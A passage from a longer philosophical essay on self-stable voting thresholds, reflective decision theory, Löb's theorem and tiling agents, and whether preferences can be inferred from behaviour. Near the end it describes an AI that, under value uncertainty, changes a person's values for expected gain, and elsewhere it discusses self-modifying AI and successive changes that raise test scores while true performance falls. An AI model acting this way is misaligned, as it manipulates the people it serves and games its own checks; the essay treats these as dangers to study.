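Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, studied a simpler kind of rule, under which a change passes if at least *s* of the *n* voters support it. The same threshold applies to proposals to change the threshold. If Uᵢ(*s*) measures how much voter *i* likes the threshold *s*, then *s* is "self-stable" if, for every other threshold *s′*,

#{*i* : Uᵢ(*s′*) > Uᵢ(*s*)} < *s*.

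In words, no alternative has enough support to replace it.

Suppose a committee has nine members, whose favourite thresholds are 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8 and 9. Their preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each member likes a threshold less the further it moves from the favourite in either direction. All nine prefer 5 to anything lower, so only five thresholds need checking:

| Current threshold | Most popular alternative | Votes for it | Votes needed | Result |
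|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | replaced |
| 6 | 7 | 4 | 6 | survives |
| 7 | 6 | 5 | 7 | survives |
| 8 | 7 | 7 | 8 | survives |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 | survives |

There are four fixed points, and the committee's path determines which one it reaches. Suppose it starts at 5. If someone proposes 6, it passes and 6 stays. If someone proposes 7 first, four members support it, and it needs one more vote. Either of the two members whose favourite is 6 could supply that vote, if they prefer 7 to 5. Five members would then prefer 6, but they need seven votes to get it.

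The stricter thresholds survive partly because they are hard to change. Eight of the nine members would prefer a threshold of 8 to one of 9, but the ninth can stop them because a threshold of 9 requires every vote. If five votes were enough to change any threshold, only 6, the median of the members' favourite thresholds, would survive. Barberà and Jackson prove that the median favourite is always self-stable if it is at least a simple majority.

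They also explain where such preferences might come from. In their model, voter *i* will favour a given change with probability pᵢ, independently of the others, and wants to be on the winning side as often as possible. If everyone has the same probability and the number of voters is odd, simple majority is the only self-stable threshold. This holds even if the voters dislike nearly every change. Each voter is more likely to be on the larger side, however the votes divide, and so wants the larger side to win.

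When the probabilities differ, there may be no self-stable threshold. Barberà and Jackson give an example with five voters, whose probabilities are ½, ½, ½, ⅜ and 3/16, and whose favourite thresholds are 2, 2, 2, 3 and 4. If the threshold is 2, the last two voters can raise it to 3, and the first three can then lower it back to 2. The group can go back and forth for ever, like Tom with his gut feelings and lists, even though each voter's preferences are orderly.

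One remedy is to rule out thresholds below a simple majority, which guarantees that a self-stable threshold exists. Another is to have a separate threshold, *S*, for changing *s*. Simple majority for ordinary business is always stable if changing it requires unanimity. The nine-member committee would keep a threshold of 5 if changing it took seven votes. A high threshold for ordinary business is fragile if a lower one is enough to change it. California required two-thirds of voters to approve school bonds, but a simple majority could change that requirement. In 2000, 53.4% of voters approved lowering it to 55%.

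A separate threshold raises the question of how many votes it should take to change *S*. Barberà and Jackson note that one could add a rule for that, then a rule for changing that rule, and so on. Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, doubts that a separate rule offers much protection, because whoever controls budgets, appointments and emergency powers can make it ineffective.

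Gafni lets voters consider rules that give some people more power than others, which Barberà and Jackson had excluded. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carl decide by majority, and each is equally likely to favour or oppose any proposal. Each gets their way three-quarters of the time. If proposals instead needed only Ann's and Bob's agreement, Ann and Bob would still get their way three-quarters of the time, but Carl would get his only half the time. Ann and Bob lose nothing by excluding Carl, so majority rule could be replaced if indifferent voters might vote for a change.

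Gafni proves that under these assumptions, among rules where extra support never hurts a proposal and a unanimous vote always prevails, only a dictatorship is sure to survive. If indifferent voters keep the current rule, this particular threat to Carl disappears. But a rule based on weighted votes is sure to survive, whatever beliefs the voters share, only if every minimal winning group has at most two members. Gafni also considers groups that could replace a rule they dislike but keep it because they expect the change to lead eventually to a rule they would like even less.

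### From a committee to one person

A person with conflicting standards is somewhat like a committee, so some of the same lessons apply. Even if each of Harriet's standards is orderly, her way of combining them may have no fixed point, or several, and the order in which she considers changes may decide where she stops. How long she keeps a standard also depends on how much it takes to change it. If she changes how she decides only when every consideration favours the change, she is like the committee with a threshold of 9. She would keep that rule through almost any amount of reflection, even if nearly everything else she believes counted against it.

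Koray's theorem is less alarming for Harriet than for a parliament, because dictatorship means something different within one person. A parliament that always obeys one member ignores everyone else, whereas a person who always lets one standard override the rest is only ranking her standards, as the utilitarian who gave up calculating did. The theorem does suggest that Harriet may need a supreme standard if she wants a method that would always choose itself, but it doesn't show which standard that should be.

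Harriet also can't easily count votes. A committee has a definite number of members, but "be kind" could be one standard or two, "be kind to friends" and "be kind to strangers". If she counts it as two, kindness gets an extra vote. Weighting the standards would avoid this, but she would need a scale for the weights, as Ana did when she tried to compare a firm judgement with a simple principle.

Koray's voters also judge a rule only by what it chooses, but many metamoral criteria concern how a person reaches a decision. Harriet, for example, might refuse to judge a dispute involving her sister even if she expected to judge it correctly. Koray and Slinko mention work by Nicolas Houy in which voters judge rules on their own merits and may object to a dictatorship that would benefit them. Koray and Slinko expected that someone might eventually combine the two approaches.

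Finally, the voters in these theorems stay the same while the rules change. A committee member who loses a vote can still vote next time, so the committee may later reverse its decision. But when Ana drops her principle about promises, she can no longer weigh it when she makes her next decision.

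## Decision theories that judge and replace themselves

Someone who changes how she makes decisions uses her old method to choose the new one, and afterwards has only the new one to judge the change by. Reflective decision theory studies which method an agent who can make such changes would adopt, and whether she would then keep it.

Ordinary decision theory compares the acts open to an agent and picks the best, and adopting a new decision method is one such act. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) explains why this isn't enough to settle which method an agent should adopt. To compare acts, an agent has to work out what would happen if it performed each of them, and decision theories disagree about how to do that. An agent comparing methods has to rely on one of these theories, so the method it adopts may depend on the theory it started with.

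### Newcomb's problem

The standard illustration is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Lena faces a clear box that holds $1,000 and a closed box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take the closed box alone or both boxes. Earlier in the week, a predictor studied her and guessed what she would do. He put the million in the closed box if he expected her to take only that one, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. He guesses correctly for 99% of people, whichever choice they make.

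Causal decision theory values an act by what it would cause. Lena's choice can't affect what is already in the closed box. If *p* is her probability that the million is there, then on average

- taking one box gives her $1,000,000 × *p*;
- taking both gives her $1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000.

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever *p* is, so causal decision theory recommends it. Evidential decision theory values an act by how things are likely to turn out given that she performs it. People who take one box average 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while people who take both average 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so evidential decision theory recommends taking one.

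The same reasoning makes evidential agents easy to exploit. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an AI that trades shares and sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the AI perfectly, finds out whether there is a scandal. He asks for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or if there is a scandal and it won't. Once the request arrives, paying would be a sign that there is no scandal, so an evidential AI pays, although paying doesn't prevent one. On average, an AI that would pay loses 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million, while one that would refuse loses 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million.

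Now suppose Lena hears about the boxes on Sunday. The predictor will study her on Monday, and she will choose on Friday. On Sunday she can still influence his prediction, because becoming a one-boxer would probably cause him to put the million in the box. According to causal decision theory, being a one-boxer is then worth $990,000 to her and being a two-boxer is worth $11,000. The theory would therefore recommend that she stop following it, and that she pay up to $979,000 for a pill that would make her take one box on Friday. Evidential decision theory has a similar problem, because the share-trading AI would do better if, before the researcher studies it, it turned itself into an AI that refuses.

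### Changing too late

This matters because causal decision theory doesn't always recommend a good replacement, so Lena can't start with a faulty theory and rely on it to correct itself. Soares and Fallenstein show that the replacement keeps part of the fault. An agent that changes at time *t* adopts the rule of doing, from then on, whatever causal reasoning at time *t* would have recommended committing to. An agent following this rule takes one box if the prediction comes after *t*, and both boxes if it came before.

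Suppose Lena first hears about the boxes on Wednesday. The predictor made his prediction on Monday, so nothing she does to herself now can change the contents. Causal reasoning therefore applies to the pill just as it does to the boxes. Whatever *p* is, a one-boxer will collect $1,000 less on Friday than a two-boxer, so she shouldn't take the pill even if it is free. The predictor nearly always foresees this, so people like Lena usually go home with $1,000.

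The rule she adopts is a fixed point because doing what causal reasoning at time *t* recommends is at least as good, by the standards of that reasoning, as doing anything else. But each day on which she might have changed has a different fixed point, so the rule she adopts depends on when she changed.

The same effect can occur without a predictor. Soares and Fallenstein describe a self-modifying agent that will play a game against an exact copy of itself. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Before the copying, the agent can cause both players to cooperate by rewriting itself, so causal decision theory recommends doing so. If the agent can first rewrite itself only after the copying, causal decision theory treats the other player's move as already settled and recommends defecting. The copy reasons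 the same way, so each gets 1 instead of 2.

An agent's past can also give other people power over it. Suppose a blackmailer has obtained an AI's original code. He can release a virus that will cost the AI and himself $150 million each unless it pays him $100 million, but he will release it only if he is sure that the AI will pay. If the AI rewrote itself to refuse, he would have foreseen this from the original code and left it alone. But an AI that reasons causally treats his reading of the code as something it can no longer affect. If it expects the blackmail to come anyway, it will conclude that refusing would cost $50 million more than paying. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it could be willing to pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite.

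### Choosing a policy in advance

Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent picks the policy (a plan for every situation it might meet) that looked best before it learned which situation it was in. It also treats its choice as determining the output of every copy or prediction of the same reasoning, past or future. If Lena had followed this theory from the start, she would take one box on Friday even if she first heard about the game on Wednesday, because the predictor worked out on Monday what her reasoning would produce.

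Her average winnings depend on both her starting theory and the date of the prediction:

| Lena's way of deciding | Prediction after Sunday | Prediction before Sunday |
|---|---|---|
| Causal theory, never revised | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Causal theory, revised by its own standards on Sunday | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Updateless theory from the start | $990,000 | $990,000 |

Updateless agents also do things that look foolish. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks Lena for $10. If it lands tails, he gives her $100, but only if she would have paid on heads. A policy of paying is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45 on average. If Lena is updateless, she therefore pays the $10 even after seeing heads, when she knows she will get nothing for it.

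This theory does seem to approve of itself. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) proved in *Understanding Trust* that an updateless agent never strictly prefers a policy that includes modifying itself, provided its success depends only on how it behaves and not on how it thinks. For any policy that includes a self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without one, and by assumption it does equally well. Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying, because the agent settles everything in one enormous calculation and so never has to trust a later self that might think of something new.

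Demski and colleagues also consider an earlier version of the theory, in which an agent chooses one response at a time and can fail to coordinate its choices. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button, then loses its memory of the choice and has to press one again. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If the agent thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its other choice is red, red looks better, and it may miss the $10. It would then have a reason to become an agent that plans both choices together. Demski and colleagues prove that an agent using the earlier version also would not choose to modify itself, provided that such coordination problems don't arise and several other conditions hold. One condition requires the agent to know how good its later choices will be before it knows what they are. They compare this to knowing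 how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

Both theorems also assume that an agent's planned self-modifications have exactly one end result, which bears directly on whether the idealisation is well-defined. Demski and colleagues exclude cases in which the result depends on the order of the modifications, which is Ana's problem, and cases in which the modifications go round in a loop, which is Tom's. The theorems therefore apply only to agents who have neither problem.

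The theorems also don't single out one updateless agent. An updateless agent always judges by its prior probabilities, so in some senses it doesn't learn, as the LessWrong page *open minded updatelessness* notes. If an updateless Lena had started out certain that nobody can predict people, she would take both boxes no matter how many correct predictions she had seen. She would also have no reason, by her own prior, to change.

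### Can a theory recommend its own replacement?

Defenders of causal decision theory can reply that it never contradicted itself, because it is a criterion of rightness and not a decision procedure. By this criterion, it is rational for Lena to take the pill on Sunday, because of what the pill will cause, and to take both boxes on Friday. If the pill makes her take only one box, she acts irrationally on Friday as a result of acting rationally on Sunday. That may be odd, but a utilitarian who gives up calculating can also end up doing things that are wrong by her criterion.

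A utilitarian who calculated perfectly wouldn't need to give up calculating. Lena, however, gains from the pill even if she never makes a mistake, because the predictor rewards people for how they are disposed to choose.

The reply refutes the charge of inconsistency but leaves open what an idealised Lena would do on Friday. She takes both boxes if idealising her means making her meet the criterion at every moment. If it means giving her the procedure that the criterion recommended, her choice depends on when she adopted that procedure. The reply also exempts the criterion from revision, so it doesn't cover where Lena would end up if she revised that too.

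Some philosophers think the rival theories answer different questions, one about the best act and the other about the best policy. Demski discusses this view in *coherent care*, finds something like it in MacAskill's writing, and objects that a decision problem has to include how the agent got into it. Suppose both boxes are clear, and the predictor fills the large one for anyone who would leave the small one even after seeing the large one empty. Lena sees that the large box is empty. Leaving the small one looks absurd, but people who would leave it never see an empty large box, so their way of deciding earns more on average.

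Demski adds that a person is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, so good advice shouldn't make those decisions conflict. A causal reasoner would pay on Sunday to prevent herself from doing what causal decision theory will recommend on Friday. This is a good argument for choosing policies if the agent's purposes stay the same, but it doesn't show that Lena's earlier view should override her present one when they differ because she has since learned something. Demski also concedes that updateless decision theory has a drawback, because someone has to supply the prior. Causal decision theory can use Lena's beliefs on the day, including her beliefs about causes.

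### Löb's theorem

Another difficulty arises even when an agent and its replacement have the same goals and reason in the same way. It comes from mathematical logic. Let T be a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules for deriving sentences from them. Suppose that T includes enough arithmetic for its sentences to describe T's own proofs. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, states that for any sentence P,

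if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P.

The proof uses a sentence S that refers to itself. S is the sentence "if T proves S, then P".

1. Suppose T proves S. The proof is a finite list that T can describe and check, so T also proves that it proves S. From these two results T proves P.
2. T can reproduce the reasoning of step 1, so it proves "if T proves S, then T proves P".
3. By assumption, T proves "if T proves P, then P". Combining this with step 2, T proves "if T proves S, then P".
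4. That sentence is S. T has therefore proved S, and by step 1 it proves P.

Imagine a program that controls a dam and opens a gate only after proving in T that this won't flood the valley. Acting on each proof it finds is different from asserting that T is sound, meaning that *anything* T proves is true, including things it hasn't proved yet. By Löb's theorem, the program can prove "if T proves that this opening is safe, then it is safe" only for openings that T proves safe anyway. If P is "0 = 1", the theorem also implies that T can't prove its own consistency unless T is inconsistent.

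### Approving a successor

Suppose the program could hand the dam over to a faster successor that also opens gates only after proving in T that it is safe to do so. The program acts only on proofs, so it has to prove that the successor will be safe. It can't foresee each of the successor's decisions. All it knows is that the successor will make an opening *b* only if T proves that *b* is safe. So for every possible *b*, the program has to prove

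if T proves that *b* is safe, then *b* is safe.

By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every possible opening is safe, including those that would flood the valley. A sound system can't prove that, so the program can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. It also can't approve keeping itself in charge if it has to approve its own future decisions in the same way.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied this problem and called it the Löbian obstacle. They were looking for "tiling" agents, which would approve of building agents very like themselves, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Demski and Scott Garrabrant, treats this as one case of a wider problem, in which an agent may have to trust a successor far more intelligent than itself even though it doesn't fully understand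 its own goals.

One way round the obstacle is to make each successor weaker. If T⁺ is T with the added axiom that T is sound, an agent that reasons in T⁺ can approve a successor that reasons in T. That successor can approve only a still weaker one, so this is a poor way to self-improve, because each generation can prove less than the one before. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found two ways to build an endless series of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power.

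That paper also explains why delegating is harder than acting. The program has to accept one judgement to open a gate on the successor's advice, but it has to accept in advance every judgement the successor might make to put the successor in charge. The paper suggests letting the successor search for proofs but not act on them. The program could then check each proof itself, although it would have to stay in charge. A self-modifying machine might similarly forbid changes to certain parts of its code.

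James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) describes a more direct approach, which he notes is not new. He imagines programs that must answer whether they would like some chocolate and whether they accept another program as their successor. The aim is for every program in the chain to take the chocolate. A program might accept only successors that it can prove are *good*, meaning that they and all their successors will take the chocolate. By Löb's theorem, such a program can't accept itself as a successor.

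Payor redefines a good program as one that takes chocolate and accepts only successors for which there is a proof that they are good in the same sense. The program now has to show only that a proof will exist for each successor it accepts, rather than that all later proofs will be correct. It can show this about itself immediately, because it accepts a successor only after finding such a proof. Payor considers the solution brittle. The program can accept itself but gains no general trust in its own reasoning, so it would still reject a harmless successor that accepted others after proving only that a proof of their goodness exists.

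### Trusting later beliefs

Agents that reason with probabilities may escape the obstacle. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent could then approve a successor that is very likely to be right, without proving that it always will be.

The best-developed account of such reasoning is logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them, and revises the probabilities as it calculates. It only has to avoid inconsistencies that a bettor could easily find and exploit, whereas ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner has already worked out everything that follows from its beliefs.

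Logical inductors also trust their future selves in a precise sense. According to Payor, a logical inductor's present probability for a claim, conditional on its later self assigning that claim probability *p*, tends towards *p* over time. For example, an inductor that hasn't calculated a certain distant digit of π might assign 10% to the claim that the digit is a 7. Conditional on its later self assigning 95%, it will assign about 95% now, without having to prove that its later self will be right.

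Ordinary people might recognise this kind of self-approval, since they too expect to know more after thinking longer. But it holds only in the limit. Payor adds that the guarantees allow for a finite amount of bad or even adversarial influence on the probabilities along the way, and Demski and colleagues say that an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. The property also covers only beliefs, so a later self might be right about every digit of π and still have different goals.

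Demski and colleagues would like to combine logical induction with updateless decision theory, but an updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs, which for a logical inductor are its worst. A 2023 attempt produced a version that they describe as not very good, and it yielded no theorem about self-approval. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski (2024) reports a limited result for another decision theory based on logical induction. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned working note, extends the 2025 theorem to agents that make errors and learn from them. Under its conditions, any advantage such an agent sees in modifying itself shrinks to zero on average.

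*Abram Demski*, a page from the research training programme MATS, describes how Demski has made perfecting decision theory a lower priority than working out when one logical inductor should trust another. One inductor represents human science and philosophy, and the other represents progress in AI.

### Tests instead of proofs

Builders of self-improving software usually test a change before adopting it. This avoids the demand for proof, but Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, show that no automatic test can be perfect if a change can be any program. They imagine a gate that always either accepts or rejects a proposed program. A program counts as good if it eventually stops and outputs 1, and the current program outputs 0. Someone then proposes a program that runs the gate on its own code and outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it,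 so the gate's verdict is wrong either way.

Moser and colleagues prove that even a randomised gate can't keep its chance of error to a third in every case. They recover a guarantee by limiting the number of proposals and the time spent evaluating each program, since the gate can then try everything. But this guarantees only that the programs do better within the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of changes in which the test score rises at every step while true performance falls. The same can happen to a person who judges each new working habit by the next month's output. If she sleeps a little less every month, every change may pass her test while her health gets worse.

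Success at the first step may also be no evidence of success at the second. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) concerns the software around a language model that lets it act as an agent. It describes an agent that succeeds at one task in four and produces a successor that succeeds at two in four. In one version of the case, a further change raises this to three in four, while in another, no later change makes any difference. The two versions are identical up to and including the first improvement, so no test at that stage could distinguish them.

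*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes replacing exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. This weaker requirement seems sensible, but someone has to renew the trust when the period ends. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that a revised system may have different standards for accepting its next revision, so any guarantee about the old system needs checking again. The survey treats it as an open question whether goals would survive many revisions in systems built on language models.

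### People who don't need proof

The Löbian obstacle stops only agents that refuse to act without a proof, and nobody demands a proof before changing how she makes decisions. If Harriet wonders whether to trust the person she will be after a year of reflection, she can consider how earlier changes turned out and what her friends think of them. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that even machines gain little from insisting on proof. Any proof about the outside world rests on assumed probabilities, so its conclusion is no more reliable than a statistical estimate.

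Löb's theorem may still limit what an idealised Harriet could be like. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) examines the standard formal models of knowledge and belief, which economists, computer scientists and philosophers use to describe ideal reasoners. These models become inconsistent once the reasoner can form sentences about her own knowledge or beliefs, because they let her assume that whatever she knows or believes is true. Idealising Harriet as a perfect reasoner in one of these models would therefore produce a contradiction. The actual Harriet avoids this problem because she admits that some of her beliefs are probably false. The paper offers two weaker logics that also avoid it.

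The date on which someone starts examining his way of deciding can affect the result for anyone whom other people judge by character, and this dependence has nothing to do with proof. Suppose Dev values acts only by what they cause, and in May a lender who is good at judging character will decide whether to lend him money without a contract. If Dev examines his way of deciding in April, he has a reason to become someone who repays, because the lender will notice. If he first examines it in June, when he already has the money and faces no penalty for keeping it, the same standards give him no reason to become someone who repays that loan. An updateless Dev would repay regardless of when he examined his way of deciding. All three versions of Dev would approve of how they decide.

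## Whether a person's standards can be inferred from behaviour

To idealise Dev by his own standards, an observer first has to know what they are. If Dev keeps the lender's money and values acts only by what they cause, there may be nothing to correct. If he keeps it despite thinking that people should repay their debts, an idealised Dev would pay. The observer therefore has to decide which parts of Dev's decision procedure are standards and which are mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour doesn't settle this, even for an observer who knows what Dev would do in every situation and favours simple explanations.

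### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts. The reward function R gives every action in every situation a number from −1 to 1, which represents how much the person wants it. The planner *p* turns these wants into a policy π, which is a list of what the person does in each situation. All of the person's reasoning belongs to the planner, including its biases. A pair (*p*, R) fits the person if

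*p*(R) = π.

The observer knows the policy π and wants to find the reward function R. But every reward function fits π, because one possible planner produces π whatever reward function it is given. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without further assumptions.

Some uncertainty about rewards is harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best. If people were perfectly rational, an observer could remove much of the remaining uncertainty by watching them in many different settings. But if the observer is also unsure how rational they are, the observer can explain each new action either as what they wanted or as a mistake.

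Three "degenerate" pairs fit any behaviour at all:

- **Fully rational:** the person wants to do exactly what they do in each situation, and always takes the most rewarding action.
- **Fully anti-rational:** the person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and always takes the least rewarding action.
- **Indifferent:** the person wants nothing, and the planner ignores rewards.

### Joe eats the cake

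Suppose Joe eats cake in the cafeteria when he could have had fruit. Later, in front of the mirror, he says he wishes he had chosen the fruit. At least three readings fit both what he did and what he said:

| Reading | What Joe wants | Where he goes wrong | What an idealised Joe would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak will | Good health more than cake | In the cafeteria, where the sight of cake overpowers him | Eat fruit |
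| Needless guilt | Cake more than a small gain in health | At the mirror, where he is full and forgets how good cake is | Eat cake and feel fine |
| No mistake | To eat cake in the cafeteria and express regret at the mirror | Nowhere | Eat cake and express regret |

Further evidence may not help. If Joe pays a friend to keep him out of the cafeteria, he may be guarding against his weak will, or needless guilt may be making him spend money as well as go without cake. He may also simply want to pay the friend. The fully rational pair explains the payment this way, because it treats everything he does as something he wants to do.

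*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this problem with physics. If two theories always make the same predictions, no observation can change their relative probability, but physicists can use either one. Joe's friend doesn't have this freedom. She has to hide the cake, reassure him or leave him alone, depending on which reading she believes.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

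Most people would reject the "no mistake" reading as contrived, and they might expect a preference for simple explanations to exclude it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Their argument has three steps:

1. A short instruction, "apply the planner to the rewards", turns any pair that fits into the policy. So no such pair can be much simpler than the policy.
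2. Another short instruction turns the policy into a degenerate pair. For the fully rational pair, it is "give a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else".
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore almost as simple as any pair that fits.

For example, suppose it takes 1,000,000 bits to describe everything Joe does and at most 100 bits to write each instruction. Then every pair that fits needs at least 999,900 bits, and the degenerate pairs need at most 1,000,100.

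We can't even distinguish what Joe wants from its exact opposite by choosing the simplest explanation of his behaviour. If a planner and a set of rewards together fit his behaviour, we can reverse all the rewards and add an instruction to the planner to reverse them back. The new pair produces the same behaviour, and its description is hardly any longer.

These results assume a programming language in which the instructions are short. Someone could invent a language that describes the right pair with a single character, but they would already need to know which pair was right.

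Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the intended pair is *more* complex than the degenerate ones. An accurate account of Joe's mistakes has to include how large each mistake is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The intended pair has to contain many details like this, while the fully rational pair needs none because in it the person never errs. This part of the argument is a conjecture, but even if it is wrong, the observer still couldn't use simplicity to rule out the reversed pair.

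Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Counting a program's running time doesn't solve the problem. Requiring the planner and the rewards to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but it would allow mixtures of them, such as one in which Joe is indifferent on weekdays and fully rational at weekends.

*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) expresses the result in terms of information. If H measures uncertainty in bits, then

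H(R, *p*) > H(π).

For example, if Joe's three readings are equally likely, someone who knows all of his behaviour still lacks log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information about which reading is correct. The paper assumes that anyone who knew both the policy and the planner could work out the rewards. That seems reasonable for most planners, but it can't be true of one that ignores rewards.

Leftover uncertainty about a person's values can be dangerous if an AI acts on it. Suppose an AI is 99% sure that Ben's real values are the ones he had before the bliss machine, and gives a 1% chance that he really values whatever the AI makes him pursue. Leaving him alone is worth 10 in either case. Turning him into someone who pursues something very easy to get is worth 9.5 in the first case and 100 in the second. The expected value of changing him is 0.99 × 9.5 + 0.01 × 100 ≈ 10.4, which is more than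 10, so the AI changes him.

### Is there a consistent chooser underneath?

Armstrong and Mindermann's results are compatible with Joe having a true set of wants that observers can't identify. Some economists doubt that he has one. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss an experiment in which students who had a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Owning the mug is a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but that doesn't show which price is mistaken.

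Many behavioural economists deal with such cases by "purifying" people's preferences. They try to work out what someone would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues object that this treats a human being as a consistent chooser trapped in a faulty psychological shell. Psychologists can explain Joe's choice by what caught his attention, without calling one pattern of attention correct and the others mistaken.

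Suppose Joe takes cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. Infante and colleagues imagine giving him Einstein's intelligence, every published fact and Gandhi's self-control. He now knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much the fruit would improve his health. But Infante and colleagues know of no reason to think that any formula turns these facts into a single ranking. If no such formula exists, Joe breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whatever is at the front.

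The statistician Leonard Savage once corrected himself by his own standards, and his case shows the difficulty. He faced two choices:

- $500,000 for certain, or a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing;
- an 11% chance of $500,000, or a 10% chance of $2,500,000.

Savage preferred the certain $500,000 in the first choice and the chance of $2,500,000 in the second. These preferences broke the axioms of his own theory. He then imagined a draw from 100 numbered tickets. In each choice, 89 of the tickets paid the same whichever option he took, so only the other 11 mattered. For those 11, both choices were between $500,000 for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He preferred the certain money, reversed his second choice and felt he had corrected an error.

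Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with Savage changing his answer, but they doubt that he uncovered a preference he had all along. He added a third choice and trusted his feelings about it more than his feelings about the other two. His axioms required him to change one of his answers but didn't determine which.

### Replies from welfare economics

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who helped to popularise policies that "nudge" people towards better choices, replied that people's errors are often too obvious to need a definition, according to Sugden's paraphrase in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*. Some errors are obvious. Infante and colleagues accept that a household has probably made a mistake if it pays more than it needs to for exactly the same energy. But energy tariffs can be ranked by price alone, and there is no comparable way to rank cake and fruit.

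The philosopher Daniel Hausman thought Joe's case could be clear too, because if Joe generally cares about his health and deeply regrets eating sweets, we can infer that he really prefers fruit. Infante and colleagues, in *On the Econ within* (2016), replied with a fuller description of Joe, in which he also values small pleasures and thinks people can be too strict about their resolutions. At the mirror he regrets the cake, but if he had reached the cafeteria with too little money for cake, he would have regretted having to eat fruit. Regret therefore counts against either choice, depending on when he feels it.

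The economist Douglas Bernheim agrees that "true preferences" are fictions, and thinks people often weigh things up only when they have to choose. He still believes economists can identify some mistakes. In his example, Norma picks a yellow box because she thinks it contains bananas, but it contains pears. If she had known, she would have picked the red box, which contains apples. Bernheim would disregard her choice of box because it rests on a false belief, but he would not question her taste in fruit.

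Bernheim then compares the choices that remain. He counts one option as better for a person only if she never chooses the other when both are available. If she would accept anything from $3 to $5 for a mug, depending on how someone asks, he concludes only that the mug is worth between $3 and $5 to her. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, defends this approach because it respects people's own interests without assuming that they have a complete hidden ranking. The approach doesn't invent an answer for Joe, but it also gives him none if he understands both options and his choice still depends on the display.

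Sugden doubts that mistakes are this easy to identify. In an experiment by Bernheim and others, people valued the same investment described in two ways, such as $100 growing to $197 in ten years or earning 7% a year for ten years. If someone gave different values and didn't understand compound interest, the researchers treated her answer to the first description as correct. Sugden objects that the two descriptions are like two languages, and neither is more correct. Bernheim replies that people care about how much money they will get and when. If so, there seems to be good reason to trust the answer to the first description, which states the amount they would have to calculate from the second.

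*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* classifies these approaches by the axiom they use to infer welfare from behaviour. Some require that what is good for a person stay the same across contexts, while others treat the consumer as sovereign. Joe's choices vary with the display, so economists who want a stable answer may have to overrule some of his choices.

Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest aim. A doctor treating an unconscious patient might find that the patient's answers to a survey about treatments are inconsistent. She can adjust the answers to fit a consistent model and use that model to choose a treatment, without claiming to have found what the patient really wanted. This is sensible when someone has to act, but the consistency comes from the doctor's model, so the patient has no special reason to accept the result as his own.

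### Goals that contain beliefs

Bernheim's approach and the "knew more" clause in Yudkowsky's proposal both depend on separating what people believe from what they want. In a 2007 online discussion of that proposal, one reader objected that most human goals contain beliefs, and that those goals contain further beliefs. Removing them all would leave biological drives, which other animals also have. When people grieve, they miss someone's memories, hopes and convictions, including the mistaken ones.

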